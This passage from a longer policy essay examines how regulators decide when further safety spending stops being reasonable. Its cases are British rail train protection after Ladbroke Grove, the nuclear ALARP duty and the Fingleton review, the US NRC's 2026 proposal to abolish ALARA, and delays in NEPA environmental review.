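British Rail tried the equipment on two routes and in 1994 estimated that fitting it nationally would cost about £14 million for each death avoided. At the time, the government valued preventing a road death at about £0.75 million. By that measure the cost was nearly 19 times the benefit, a higher ratio than any factor in use would allow. Valuing the prevention of a death in a train crash at £2 million, to allow for the public's greater horror of such accidents, lowers the ratio to 7, which is still too high under a factor of 3 but acceptable under a factor of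 10. The smaller factor was the more natural choice because the ordinary passenger's risk was low, and in 1995 the government accepted that the railway need not fit the system everywhere.

The industry developed a cheaper alternative, the *Train Protection and Warning System*. It places transmitters on the track at the signals where passing a red light is most dangerous, chiefly those protecting junctions. One pair of transmitters, some way before the signal, triggers the brakes if a train is approaching a red light too fast. Another pair at the signal brakes any train that passes it at red. Unlike the full system, it does not monitor speed continuously, and a very fast train may not stop in time. Regulations made in August 1999 required the railway to have train protection by the start of 2004.

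Two months later, on 5 October 1999, a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station, and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people. The line was a trial route with the full system, but the local train did not carry the equipment. Its operator, Thames Trains, had considered fitting it and decided that the cost outweighed the benefit.

An estimate of expected deaths already allows for an occasional terrible accident, so a crash undermines it only by showing that such accidents are more likely than the analysts assumed. Because the full system would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash, many people saw the crash as proof that the railway had put money before lives. The crash did give some reason to think that the risk was higher than assumed, at least on that stretch of line, because drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous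 six years. The signal was hard to see, and the railway had failed to deal with it. Improving the view of one signal costs very little compared with equipping a national network. As at the New Hampshire waste site, managers were debating an expensive last step before they had finished a cheap early one.

After the crash, a joint inquiry led by the engineer and barrister John Uff and the judge Lord Cullen reconsidered the decision and reported in 2001. It supported the cheaper system as a quick improvement but also recommended a modern form of full train protection, first on the fastest lines, although this would cost far more per death avoided than the railway normally spent. The cheaper system was in place by the end of 2003, but the full one fell far behind the inquiry's timetable.

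Later figures suggest that the cheaper system worked well. By the railway industry's own estimate, the risk from trains passing red signals fell by about 90% between 2001 and the end of the decade, though better driver training and closer attention to troublesome signals also contributed. In the 25 years after Ladbroke Grove, no passenger on the national network died because a driver had missed a red signal. In October 2024 a passenger died at Talerddig in Wales when a train slid on slippery rails past its stopping point. That line already had the modern full system, but its braking depends on the wheels gripping the rails.

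The success of the cheaper system also made the full system worse value for money. With 90% of the risk gone, the same equipment would prevent only a tenth as many deaths, so preventing each one would cost £140 million instead of £14 million, in 1994 prices. The strongest remaining reasons to fit it have little to do with stopping trains from passing red signals: it lets trains run closer together and replaces signals that are wearing out.

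### Why nuclear operators go beyond the duty

British Rail argued that a safety measure cost too much, and the government agreed. Nuclear operators seem much less willing to make that argument. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that ALARP had become too strict in the nuclear industry. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes ALARP as sometimes working like a "ratchet", with ever lower risks required even when the benefit is negligible. Fingleton thought operators and regulators had concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

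Part of the explanation is that contesting a safety measure can cost more than adopting it. Suppose an inspector asks whether a plant needs another filter, which would cost £5 million and prevent £10,000 worth of harm. The cost is plainly grossly disproportionate. But if proving this would delay a multibillion-pound project by a month, the operator saves money by buying the filter. Fingleton found that operators often reason this way, and that many have little incentive to resist because they face little competition and can pass the cost on.

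In one of his examples, the developer of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already in use abroad, added expensive filters to two ventilation systems during the British assessment. They reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year, then under the standard assumption that each millisievert adds 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of fatal cancer, the filters cut that chance by 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.

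In another dispute over the same reactor, inspectors wanted to apply a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel, taken from Sizewell B, which has a different design. One way to comply was to build a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, persuaded regulators to accept lighter earthquake protection for a new building, which saved about £94 million and nine months. These two cases suggest that the duty to reduce risk has a limit, but that an operator may have to argue hard for it.

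Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, derives a radiation target for the public from a broadly acceptable risk of death of 1 in a million a year. It divides that by a 5% risk of death per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), which gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight gives about 0.08.

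ONR uses 0.02 to tell inspectors when further scrutiny is a poor use of their time, but operators must still do more if it is reasonably practicable. Fingleton found that both sides nonetheless treat the figure as a target, because ONR called it a "Basic Safety Objective" and wrote that such objectives reflect modern standards. In 2006 ONR's predecessor, HSE's nuclear inspectorate, lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the danger had hardly changed. An industry that does more than required can therefore face a stricter standard for its next plant.

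Fingleton's examples show that this overspending happens, but not how much it adds to the price of a reactor. He also did not cite the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, which makes them hard to check. And the government had asked him for ways to build faster.

His argument about wider risks does not depend on the case studies. A single reactor at Hinkley Point C can generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year. He estimates that this would avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas, along with the harm to health from burning it. A safety measure that delays the reactor prolongs that harm, but regulators can't count it when they decide whether the measure is reasonable.

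### The dispute over changing the test

Fingleton proposed that the government, rather than the regulator, define the tolerable level of nuclear risk. Risks at or below the broadly acceptable level would automatically count as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons to the contrary. He also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality, based on the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost of a measure, and whether it might prevent a desirable activity.

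The legal basis for gross disproportion is less secure than its long use suggests. In a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that changing the test would matter well beyond the nuclear industry. If the factor fell from 3 to 1, a railway would no longer have to fit the £3 million barrier.

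The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle but was more cautious about this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation instead of abolishing it. It also promised an expert panel to clarify the three bands for nuclear sites, without changing the bands or the legal dose limits. Drafting the definition will need care, because the response states the test backwards. It describes a duty to act provided that "the benefit in risk reduction is not 'grossly disproportionate' to the cost", which taken literally would excuse an operator from the measures whose benefits most exceed their cost.

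Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported in September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The regulator has begun revising its own guidance, which it expected to finalise in December 2026. In a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed to rename its numerical targets "risk indicators" and its Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels". The new names should make it clearer that the figures are meant to direct inspectors' attention, but they won't make it cheaper for an operator to disagree with an inspector.

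HSE and ONR both defend the duty. HSE values it because it sets a goal and lets the operator find the best way to reach it, although HSE concedes that deciding whether a risk is ALARP can be hard. ONR argues that the approach supports solutions that fit the particular site, but accepts that some interpretations by industry and regulators have led to disproportionate results. Specialists can also use the duty to find a limit on spending. Kotre, in *Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection*, derives formulas for the cost at which protecting hospital staff and the public from diagnostic X-rays stops being reasonable.

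Other critics think the reform itself is dangerous. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is playing down safety risks and has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), the barristers of 39 Essex Chambers ask how much the changes may weaken regulatory independence. Their worry is reasonable, since the government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security when it makes decisions.

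Nuclear developers do not always give way either. In *Sizewell C*, Scarr (2026), a critic of the planned power station on the Suffolk coast, quotes a statement that raising the plant's platform from 7.3 to 8.8 metres above sea level would be "grossly disproportionate". The platform at Hinkley Point C is 14 metres high. The two coasts differ, so the heights alone do not show that Sizewell C is less safe. But the cost of the extra 1.5 metres is blacked out in the published statement, so outsiders cannot check whether it is out of proportion to the risk of flooding.

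## Radiation protection in the United States: the proposal to drop "as low as reasonably achievable"

American users of radioactive material have two duties that resemble the British ones. They must keep radiation doses under a legal limit and then reduce them further, to a level *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA). In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear plants and other civilian uses of radioactive material, proposed to abolish the second duty and keep the limits. The agency thinks licensees often keep reducing doses after further reductions have stopped being worthwhile.

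American regulators measure dose in *rem*. One rem is 10 millisieverts, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The average British dose of 2.7 millisieverts a year is therefore 270 millirem.

### Why a lower dose always looks better

ALARA rests on the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is free of risk. If the model is right, lowering a worker's dose from 20 millirem to 10 prevents as much cancer as lowering it from 1,020 to 1,010. A low dose is therefore never in itself a reason to stop reducing exposure. The only reason to stop is the cost of further reductions, which the duty takes into account through the word "reasonably".

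Scientists can't easily test the model at the doses that most licensees deal with. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, according to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice regulators use worldwide. Below that, ordinary variation obscures any effect. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, about six would die of cancer as a result, based on the NRC's figures. Some 2,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 40 in either direction.

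Cells also repair damaged DNA, which may make small doses less harmful than the straight-line model predicts. The ICRP acknowledged this possibility in 1977. The NRC nonetheless adopted the model in 1991 as a matter of policy, because it had no convincing evidence of a safe dose.

The ICRP's original wording, from 1959, was "as low as practicable". Later versions put more emphasis on what was reasonable, but by the NRC's account, licensees came to assume that they should use any available way of reducing dose, partly because the agency could penalise them if they didn't. NPR's summary of Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) leaves out "reasonably", describing ALARA as "designed to keep radiation exposure as low as possible", a standard that would have no stopping point short of zero.

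### The price of a rem

The NRC already has a figure for how much it is worth spending to avoid radiation. It multiplies the value of a statistical life by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. In its current policy report, the NRC (2022) uses a value of $9.0 million and a risk of 5.8 in 10,000:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220

The agency rounds this to $5,200 per *person-rem*, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or the same total spread over several people, such as 10 millirem each for 100 people. The 1995 figure was $2,000, based on a value of $3 million per life and a risk of 7.3 in 10,000. The figure rose because the agency tripled its value for a life, even though its estimate of the risk fell by a fifth. With the health department's current value of $14.1 million per life, the figure would be about $8,200.

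Suppose a plant could install shielding for $200,000. If the shielding averted 20 person-rem over its life, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem and fail the test. If it averted 50 person-rem, it would cost $4,000 per person-rem and pass. About 34 installations that each averted 50 person-rem would together prevent one death, at a cost of nearly $7 million. The break-even point is 38 person-rem at the NRC's price and 24 at the updated price, so the update changes neither result. A British plant required to apply a gross disproportion factor of 3 would need to install the shielding in both cases.

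A price also lets regulators act before the argument about low doses is settled, without having to prove that some dose is harmless. If researchers found that a rem received in small amounts was only half as dangerous, the NRC could halve the price to $2,600, and the shielding that averts 50 person-rem would then fail the cost-benefit test too.

Many companies set their own dollar value for avoiding a person-rem of dose. The NRC reports that these values vary widely and are generally far above its own figure of $5,200. This is good evidence that the industry spends more on reducing doses than the regulator thinks worthwhile, though fear of the regulator may not be the only reason. A plant may also want to keep its best welders well under the dose limit so that they can work on the next repair.

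### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

The proposal follows an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 with the goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", which are fixed dose limits that require no judgment about what is reasonable.

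The NRC decided to keep LNT as its scientific model but remove ALARA. The limits would stay at 5,000 millirem a year for workers and 100 for the public. Below those limits, a "graded approach to dose management" would set duties according to dose.

| Who receives the dose | Expected dose per year | What the licensee does |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Above 100 millirem | Trains them in radiation safety |
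| Workers | Above 500 millirem | Monitors each worker's dose |
| Workers | Above 5,000 millirem | Uses a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Public | Below 25 millirem | Need not analyse further reductions |
| Public | 25 to 100 millirem | Compares the cost and benefit of further reductions |
| Public | Above 100 millirem | Needs the NRC's permission, case by case |

Licensees already have to train and monitor workers at these doses. The 25-millirem level and the $5,200-per-person-rem test are new, and the NRC plans to put both in guidance rather than in the rule. Licensees could propose other methods, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) points out that the $5,200 is only an example of a reasonable cost.

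Each year of exposure to a dose of 25 millirem carries a risk of death of about 12 in a million. British nuclear inspectors usually stop pressing for improvements at 2 millirem, a risk of one in a million. The American figure is stricter than it looks, because licensees calculate it for a hypothetical neighbour who receives the greatest possible dose from local food and from time spent near the plant, and real neighbours would receive less.

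Like the American test for chemicals in the workplace, however, the 25-millirem level does not depend on how many people are exposed. If 100,000 people each received 20 millirem a year, the total would be 2,000 person-rem a year, which the NRC would value at about $10 million. The plant's operator would not have to consider whether a $1 million filter could halve that dose. No existing plant is likely to come close to this. Earlier EPA studies of airborne emissions from 412 facilities found that most gave the most exposed person no more than 1 millirem a year, and none gave more than 10.

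### Why the agency did not declare a safe dose

The simplest stopping rule would let licensees stop reducing doses once they were below a safe level. The NRC concluded that the science does not support a safe level. Small doses would be harmless only if cells always repaired the damage or if a single track of radiation could not cause any, and the agency's scientists thought both unlikely.

The NRC also cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which found that if a safe dose exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, so basing it on such a threshold would mean lowering it by at least 80% rather than raising it.

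Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to raise the dose limit for the public a hundredfold. They relied on *hormesis*, the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for the theory.

### Why it did not just explain "reasonably"

The agency's other option was to keep ALARA and clarify it. It had already tried this when it refused the petitions, writing that ALARA required licensees to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose or use every possible method. In 2026 it still considers that description correct, but says nobody could tell when a reduction was sufficient and inspectors could enforce the duty inconsistently. It therefore doubts that another clarification would bring "an enduring resolution".

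The 2021 explanation was a weak test of whether clarifying ALARA would work, though, because it did not specify how much protection was enough. The NRC could have kept ALARA and written into the rule that a measure is reasonable if it costs less than $5,200 per person-rem. Its proposal comes close to this, and the agency describes the cost-benefit test as a return to what ALARA originally meant.

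But the proposal also changes the purpose of reducing doses. ALARA calls for lower doses because they mean lower risk, whereas the graded approach has licensees manage doses so that nobody exceeds the limit. The NRC writes that going below the public limit is not in itself necessary for health. This fits poorly with a model in which every rem carries the same risk. If a $500 change to a work schedule lowered ten workers' doses from 400 millirem to 100, it would avert 3 person-rem, which the NRC would value at $15,600. Yet the workers are already so far below the limit that they don't need the change to stay under it, and the proposal does not clearly require the plant to make it.

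This is the most serious flaw in the proposal, and it would be easy to fix. The NRC could require any measure that passes the cost-benefit test, at least where the dose is large enough to justify the calculation.

### Whether doses would rise

Ho Nieh, the chairman of the NRC, argues that the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard of safety, because the limits stay the same. He told the Associated Press that he expects little to change at large existing plants and that companies designing smaller reactors would benefit most (McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). This is plausible, because a designer has to choose the thickness of a wall years before an inspector can judge whether it was reasonable. But the clarity would come mostly from the guidance, and the NRC plans to issue the parts containing the $5,200 test only after the rule.

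The limits alone do not protect workers very well. On the NRC's figures, a worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would have a chance of about 1 in 340 of dying from it, almost three times the risk that British regulators treat as unacceptable. After two such years the worker would have received 10 rem. The ICRP finds that harm among atomic bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about that level, although the survivors received their dose all at once, which may be more harmful. The ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 2 rem a year around 1990, but the NRC chose not to follow. Its announcement of the 2026 proposal nevertheless describes the limits as "set well below levels associated with known health effects" (NRC (2026)).

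Workers rarely receive more than a small fraction of the dose limit. The NRC attributes this to licensees' efforts, which it says are generally based on ALARA. Today's low doses are therefore partly a result of the duty the agency wants to remove, so they don't show that doses would stay low without it. Doses may well stay low at existing plants, which have trained staff and settled routines. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that current licensees would already comply with the new rule and could continue as before. A new company with little money and no such routines might behave differently.

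The proposal also makes it easier to exceed the annual dose limits. A plant could let a worker use the allowance left over from the past five years, up to a total of twice the annual limit in any one year. Someone who had received 1 rem in each of those years would have 20 rem unused and could receive up to 10 rem this year. The existing rules allow a similar doubling for exceptional work, but they require so much paperwork that no licensee has used the option since 1991. The NRC can also approve a higher limit for the public at a particular site, currently up to 500 millirem a year. The proposal would remove that ceiling, although the agency expects to approve higher limits mainly for short periods or small populations.

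Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, also list higher thresholds for *effluents*, the radioactive gases and liquids that plants release. The NRC would raise its standard for these from 10 millirem a year to 25. For someone exposed at the limit for 70 years, the added risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 1,100. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The NRC replies that both risks are tiny compared with the 1-in-5 chance of dying of cancer anyway. Almost any single hazard looks tiny compared with that figure, so the comparison doesn't help decide whether reducing this one is worth the money.

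The looser limit for hospital patients' carers is much easier to defend. Some patients remain radioactive for a time after treatment, and the proposal would let a parent or spouse looking after one receive up to 2 rem without special permission. A dose of 2 rem adds a little more than 1 in 1,000 to the carer's risk of fatal cancer. In return the patient gets company and help, and the carer, unlike people living near a plant, has agreed to the risk.

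Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, raised a broader objection when President Trump signed the order in 2025. He warned that compromising the NRC's independence would all but guarantee a serious accident or release of radiation. Dropping ALARA has little bearing on that fear, because ALARA chiefly concerns routine doses, but the proposal also covers accidents. For some accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle, the NRC would raise the highest acceptable dose to people nearby from 2.5 or 6.3 rem to 10 rem. The NRC's reason is that analysts spend a great deal of effort on doses that would result only from very unlikely events.

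### How much the change would save

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to nuclear plants, it would come to about one cent per megawatt-hour, while wholesale electricity usually sells for tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. Abolishing ALARA ought to save much more than this if the rule makes nuclear power expensive.

The NRC expects the proposal to cut paperwork by about 37,000 hours a year. Nearly 90% of that saving would be outside nuclear power, in industrial radiography, where inspectors use radiation to look for flaws in welds and other metal parts.

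The estimate does not settle whether ALARA has been costly. Existing plants have already paid for their thick walls and filters, and changing the rules will not recover that money. The NRC also says that it could not quantify every saving. The largest savings, if they exist, would come from simpler designs and quicker licensing for reactors that have not been built yet. The developer of the British reactor added expensive filters for almost no reduction in dose, so such costs can arise. But the NRC claims that ALARA may do society more harm than the radiation it prevents, by discouraging the use of nuclear technology. Savings of $9.53 million a year are very weak support for so large a claim, which needs evidence about the cost of new reactors.

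A small increase in dose would cancel the estimated savings of $9.53 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, it would take about 1,800 person-rem a year, or an extra 10 millirem for each of 180,000 people. On the NRC's figures, that dose would cause roughly one death. At the updated price of $8,200, fewer than 1,200 person-rem would be enough. If licensees dropped only measures that fail the cost-benefit test, their savings would always exceed the value assigned to the extra dose. But they might also drop cheap measures that pass the test, and the proposal does too little to prevent that.

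### When protection against radiation causes other harm

Excessive protection can harm workers in ways that an estimate of industry savings leaves out. Kathryn Higley, a radiation specialist at Oregon State University, gives the example of a respirator, which keeps a worker from inhaling radioactive dust but can cause heat stress.

Suppose a respirator would spare a worker 10 millirem. That lowers the chance of a fatal cancer by about 1 in 170,000, which is worth $52 at the NRC's price. If wearing the respirator in the heat raises the chance of a fatal collapse or fall by more than it lowers the chance of a fatal cancer, it makes the job more dangerous. It may not even reduce the dose, because a worker who can't see or breathe easily takes longer to finish, and if there is radiation in the room as well as dust, the extra minutes add to the exposure.

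The example is a strong argument against reducing doses automatically but a weaker one for abolishing ALARA, because a respirator that endangers the worker was never a reasonable way to reduce the dose, and the NRC's existing rules already require licensees to consider how respirators affect workers' health and safety. The $5,200 test would not prevent the mistake either unless the plant counted the heat as well as the price of the mask. If the dust were so radioactive that a respirator averted 5 rem, wearing it would reduce the worker's risk of death by about 1 in 340, and the plant should use it and find a way to keep the worker cool.

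### Where the proposal stands

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. More than 550 people joined a public meeting in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and the staff ran out of time to answer all their questions. The agency also asked the public how high the 100-millirem limit should be if it were raised, so the limit may change.

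The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules. In March the NRC said it was on course to meet it, as Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported, but the radiation rule has since slipped. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's schedule, listed the final version for 31 December. By 1 September its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed it for 17 February 2027. In October the NRC finished a separate rule on the use of test data from government reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order.

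In early December 2026 the radiation rule was still a proposal, so ALARA continued to bind the NRC's licensees. It no longer applied to the reactors the Department of Energy oversees, because the department had already removed ALARA from its own regulations. AIP reported that Congress and nuclear experts had mixed reactions to that change.

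## Environmental review: when studying every possible effect delays the project

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies only to study risks, whereas American rules on chemicals and radiation require someone to reduce them. Before an agency builds, funds or approves a project that could significantly affect the environment, it must describe the likely effects and compare alternatives, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one. Doing more for safety under NEPA therefore means doing another study, so the agency has to decide when it knows enough.

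### What another study is worth

A study is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt solar plant, and a biologist proposes another bat survey that would delay the project by six months. The plant could generate about 0.55 terawatt-hours in that time. If gas-fired plants generate the electricity instead, they will emit about 220,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at the rate Fingleton assumed for gas. At an assumed $100 of harm per tonne, the delay costs $22 million. If the survey has a 10% chance of finding a problem the developer could fix, fixing it would have to be worth at least $220 million to justify the delay.

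This calculation is rough. The solar plant would close six months later too, so the clean electricity isn't entirely lost, though by then it would probably replace less gas. The result depends mostly on the delay. If the biologist can do the survey while engineers are still designing the plant, the survey costs only her fee, and a 10% chance of finding a problem worth a few million dollars could easily justify the fee.

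### Three levels of review

Agencies sort projects into three levels by the harm they expect.

| Level | Which projects | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Types that normally have no significant effect, such as repaving a road | Checks that nothing unusual applies, often on a short form |
| Environmental assessment | Those whose effects might be significant | Writes a shorter study, then either finds no significant impact or moves to a full statement |
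| Environmental impact statement | Those likely to have significant effects | Studies effects and alternatives in full, and takes public comments on a draft |

The categorical exclusion is a screening threshold that keeps most decisions out of the slow process. Impact statements make up roughly 1% of NEPA reviews, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that oversees the Act. The Council's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025) counts 1,903 final statements from 2010 to 2024, about 127 a year. But that 1% includes many of the largest projects, and one long power line may matter more than a thousand repaved roads.

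The sorting takes no account of a project's benefits. A solar farm covers a lot of land, so it can need a full statement, just as a mine does. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *NEPA Timelines for Clean Energy Projects* found that solar and wind projects have the longest statements among clean-energy projects, while nuclear and hydroelectric projects tend to have the shortest.

### Why reviews grow

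In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that judges could strictly enforce NEPA's procedures. Opponents of a project could then ask a court to cancel its approval because the agency had left out an effect, but not because it had studied an unnecessary one.

Suppose an agency has drafted an environmental impact statement for a power line, and someone comments that it omits glare from the pylons. A chapter on glare would take two months to write. Without it, there is a 10% chance that a court will send the statement back, which would delay the project by two years. The expected delay from leaving the chapter out is 2.4 months (10% of 24), so the agency writes it, even if everyone there is sure that glare won't affect the decision.

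If 20 people each raise a different effect and the agency reasons the same way every time, it writes 20 chapters and takes 40 months. If it wrote none of them, there would be an 88% chance that a court would fault at least one omission. The expected delay would be 21 months, assuming the court sent the statement back once for all the faults together, so the agency would finish sooner on average by ignoring all 20 comments. But an official who considers the comments one at a time, assuming the rest of the statement is sound, would never notice this. Few officials would want to be the one who left out the effect that lost the case, either.

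Longer preparation seems to protect agencies in court. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reports a correlation between the time an agency spends on its documents and its victories in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. But it also makes decisions about logging, which has well-organised opponents, so its speed may not be the reason.

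### How long the statements are and how long they take

The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found that 1,161 environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2017 took a mean of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.6 years, from the agency's first public notice to its final decision. A quarter took less than 2.2 years. Reviews have since become faster. The Council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which has the newest official figures, reports a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. That is 28% less than in 2020 and 20% less than in 2010, which implies medians of about 3.1 years in 2020 and 2.8 years in 2010.

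The older report measures the time up to the decision and the newer one only up to the final statement, so part of the apparent fall from 3.6 years to 2.2 comes from the change in method. The comparison with 2020 uses a single method and is more reliable. Even so, an agency can do much of its work before it publishes the first notice, which would make a review look faster than it was. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that the White House still gives 4.5 years as the average for an energy project. That matches the mean for all statements in the older report and is about twice the recent median.

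The length of statements has also risen and fallen. The R Street Institute reports that the median reached 490 pages in 2016, compared with a historical median of 397, and fell to 312 in 2019. The Council found a mean of 661 pages for 2013 to 2018, which is higher than these medians because a few very long statements pull up the average. Clean-energy statements average more than 1,000 pages.

### Whether review causes the delay

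Resources for the Future reported in July 2025 that opponents had sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed a full environmental impact statement. According to Joule Post, challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. A 15-month delay to the 500-megawatt solar plant would add about 550,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning gas.

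Opponents probably sue over the larger and more controversial projects, which would have been slow anyway, so lawsuits may not explain all 15 months. But the comparison leaves out the time agencies spend writing unnecessary chapters to avoid a lawsuit, because this slows unchallenged projects too. It also leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a long fight.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the cases about energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Disputes that reach an appeals court last longer than most, so this average overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit. Most of these suits delayed projects for years without exposing an unlawful review, but agencies lost more than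 a quarter of them.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which is sceptical of reform, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. By some estimates, up to 98% of decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. The Center also cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service study that found little data showing that NEPA contributed significantly to delays. In a 2022 study of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions, John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny traced many delays to staff shortages, unstable budgets, slow applicants and the requirements of other laws.

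These findings are compatible with the litigation figures, because Forest Service decisions are mostly small and the lawsuits mostly concern large projects. A shortage of staff also doesn't show that the reviews are the right length. An ecologist who spends two months writing about glare can't review the next permit, so padding makes the shortage worse. If staffing is the bottleneck, hiring more ecologists would save time without giving up any useful study, and reformers should probably have tried that first.

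### Whether review improves projects

There is much less research on the benefits. Ruple and Mark Capone reported in 2016 that the oil and gas projects agencies approved in the Mountain West after a full statement had smaller expected effects than the versions companies first proposed. This is evidence that a duty to study can change decisions, but the effects are predictions, other environmental laws may have forced some of the changes, and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants.

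The review of New York's congestion charge delayed an environmental benefit but also found something useful. In 2019 the state legislature authorised a toll on vehicles entering the busiest part of Manhattan. The toll needed federal approval, which required a review under NEPA. The federal government took until March 2021 to decide on the level of review, and chose the environmental assessment, which is meant to be the shorter study. The assessment ran to more than 4,000 pages with its appendices, and ended in June 2023 with a finding of no significant impact. The toll began in January 2025, and about a tenth fewer vehicles then entered the zone.

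The assessment took only 27 months of the nearly six years between the state law and the toll. Governor Kathy Hochul also delayed the toll by suspending the plan for several months in 2024. The study showed that the toll would push some lorries onto roads through the South Bronx, where asthma is common, and the transport authority promised more than $100 million for measures such as cleaner lorries and air filters in schools. An assessment limited to such local effects might have prompted the same measures in far fewer pages.

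### Limits on pages and time

In 2023 Congress limited an environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project, and gave agencies two years to finish it. An environmental assessment may run to 75 pages and take one year. The page limits exclude appendices, so an agency can keep unnecessary material by moving it there. The deadline is harder to evade, although an agency could extend it in writing under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

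Neither limit separates useful study from useless study. An agency short of time should drop the chapter on glare, but if it fears a lawsuit, it may keep every chapter and do them all badly.

In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing the central regulations that had bound all agencies since 1978. Each agency now follows its own procedures. An agency can therefore drop requirements that never suited its work, but it can also drop valuable ones, and a developer who needs approval from four agencies may face four sets of procedures. A bill that senators introduced in September 2026 would partly reverse this change by directing the Council to promote standard procedures across agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

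### The Seven County ruling

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still faulted the board for not sufficiently studying the drilling the line would encourage and the refining that would follow. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to ELR's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court ruled that courts must give agencies substantial deference and that the board did not have to consider separate projects that were remote in time and place.

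When courts defer to an agency, it has less reason to pad its review. If deference cuts the chance of losing a lawsuit over glare from 10% to 3%, the expected delay from omitting that chapter falls to about three weeks, and the agency can stop writing chapters that take two months. But the same calculation applies to a chapter that would have revealed a serious problem, because the agency's fear of a lawsuit never depended on whether a chapter was useful.

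The part about remote effects is harder to judge. The board does not regulate drilling or refining, and if it would have approved the railway regardless of what happened at the wells, writing more about the wells was useless. But the railway was meant to move more oil, so burning that oil may well have been its largest environmental effect, and the board could have rejected the railway.

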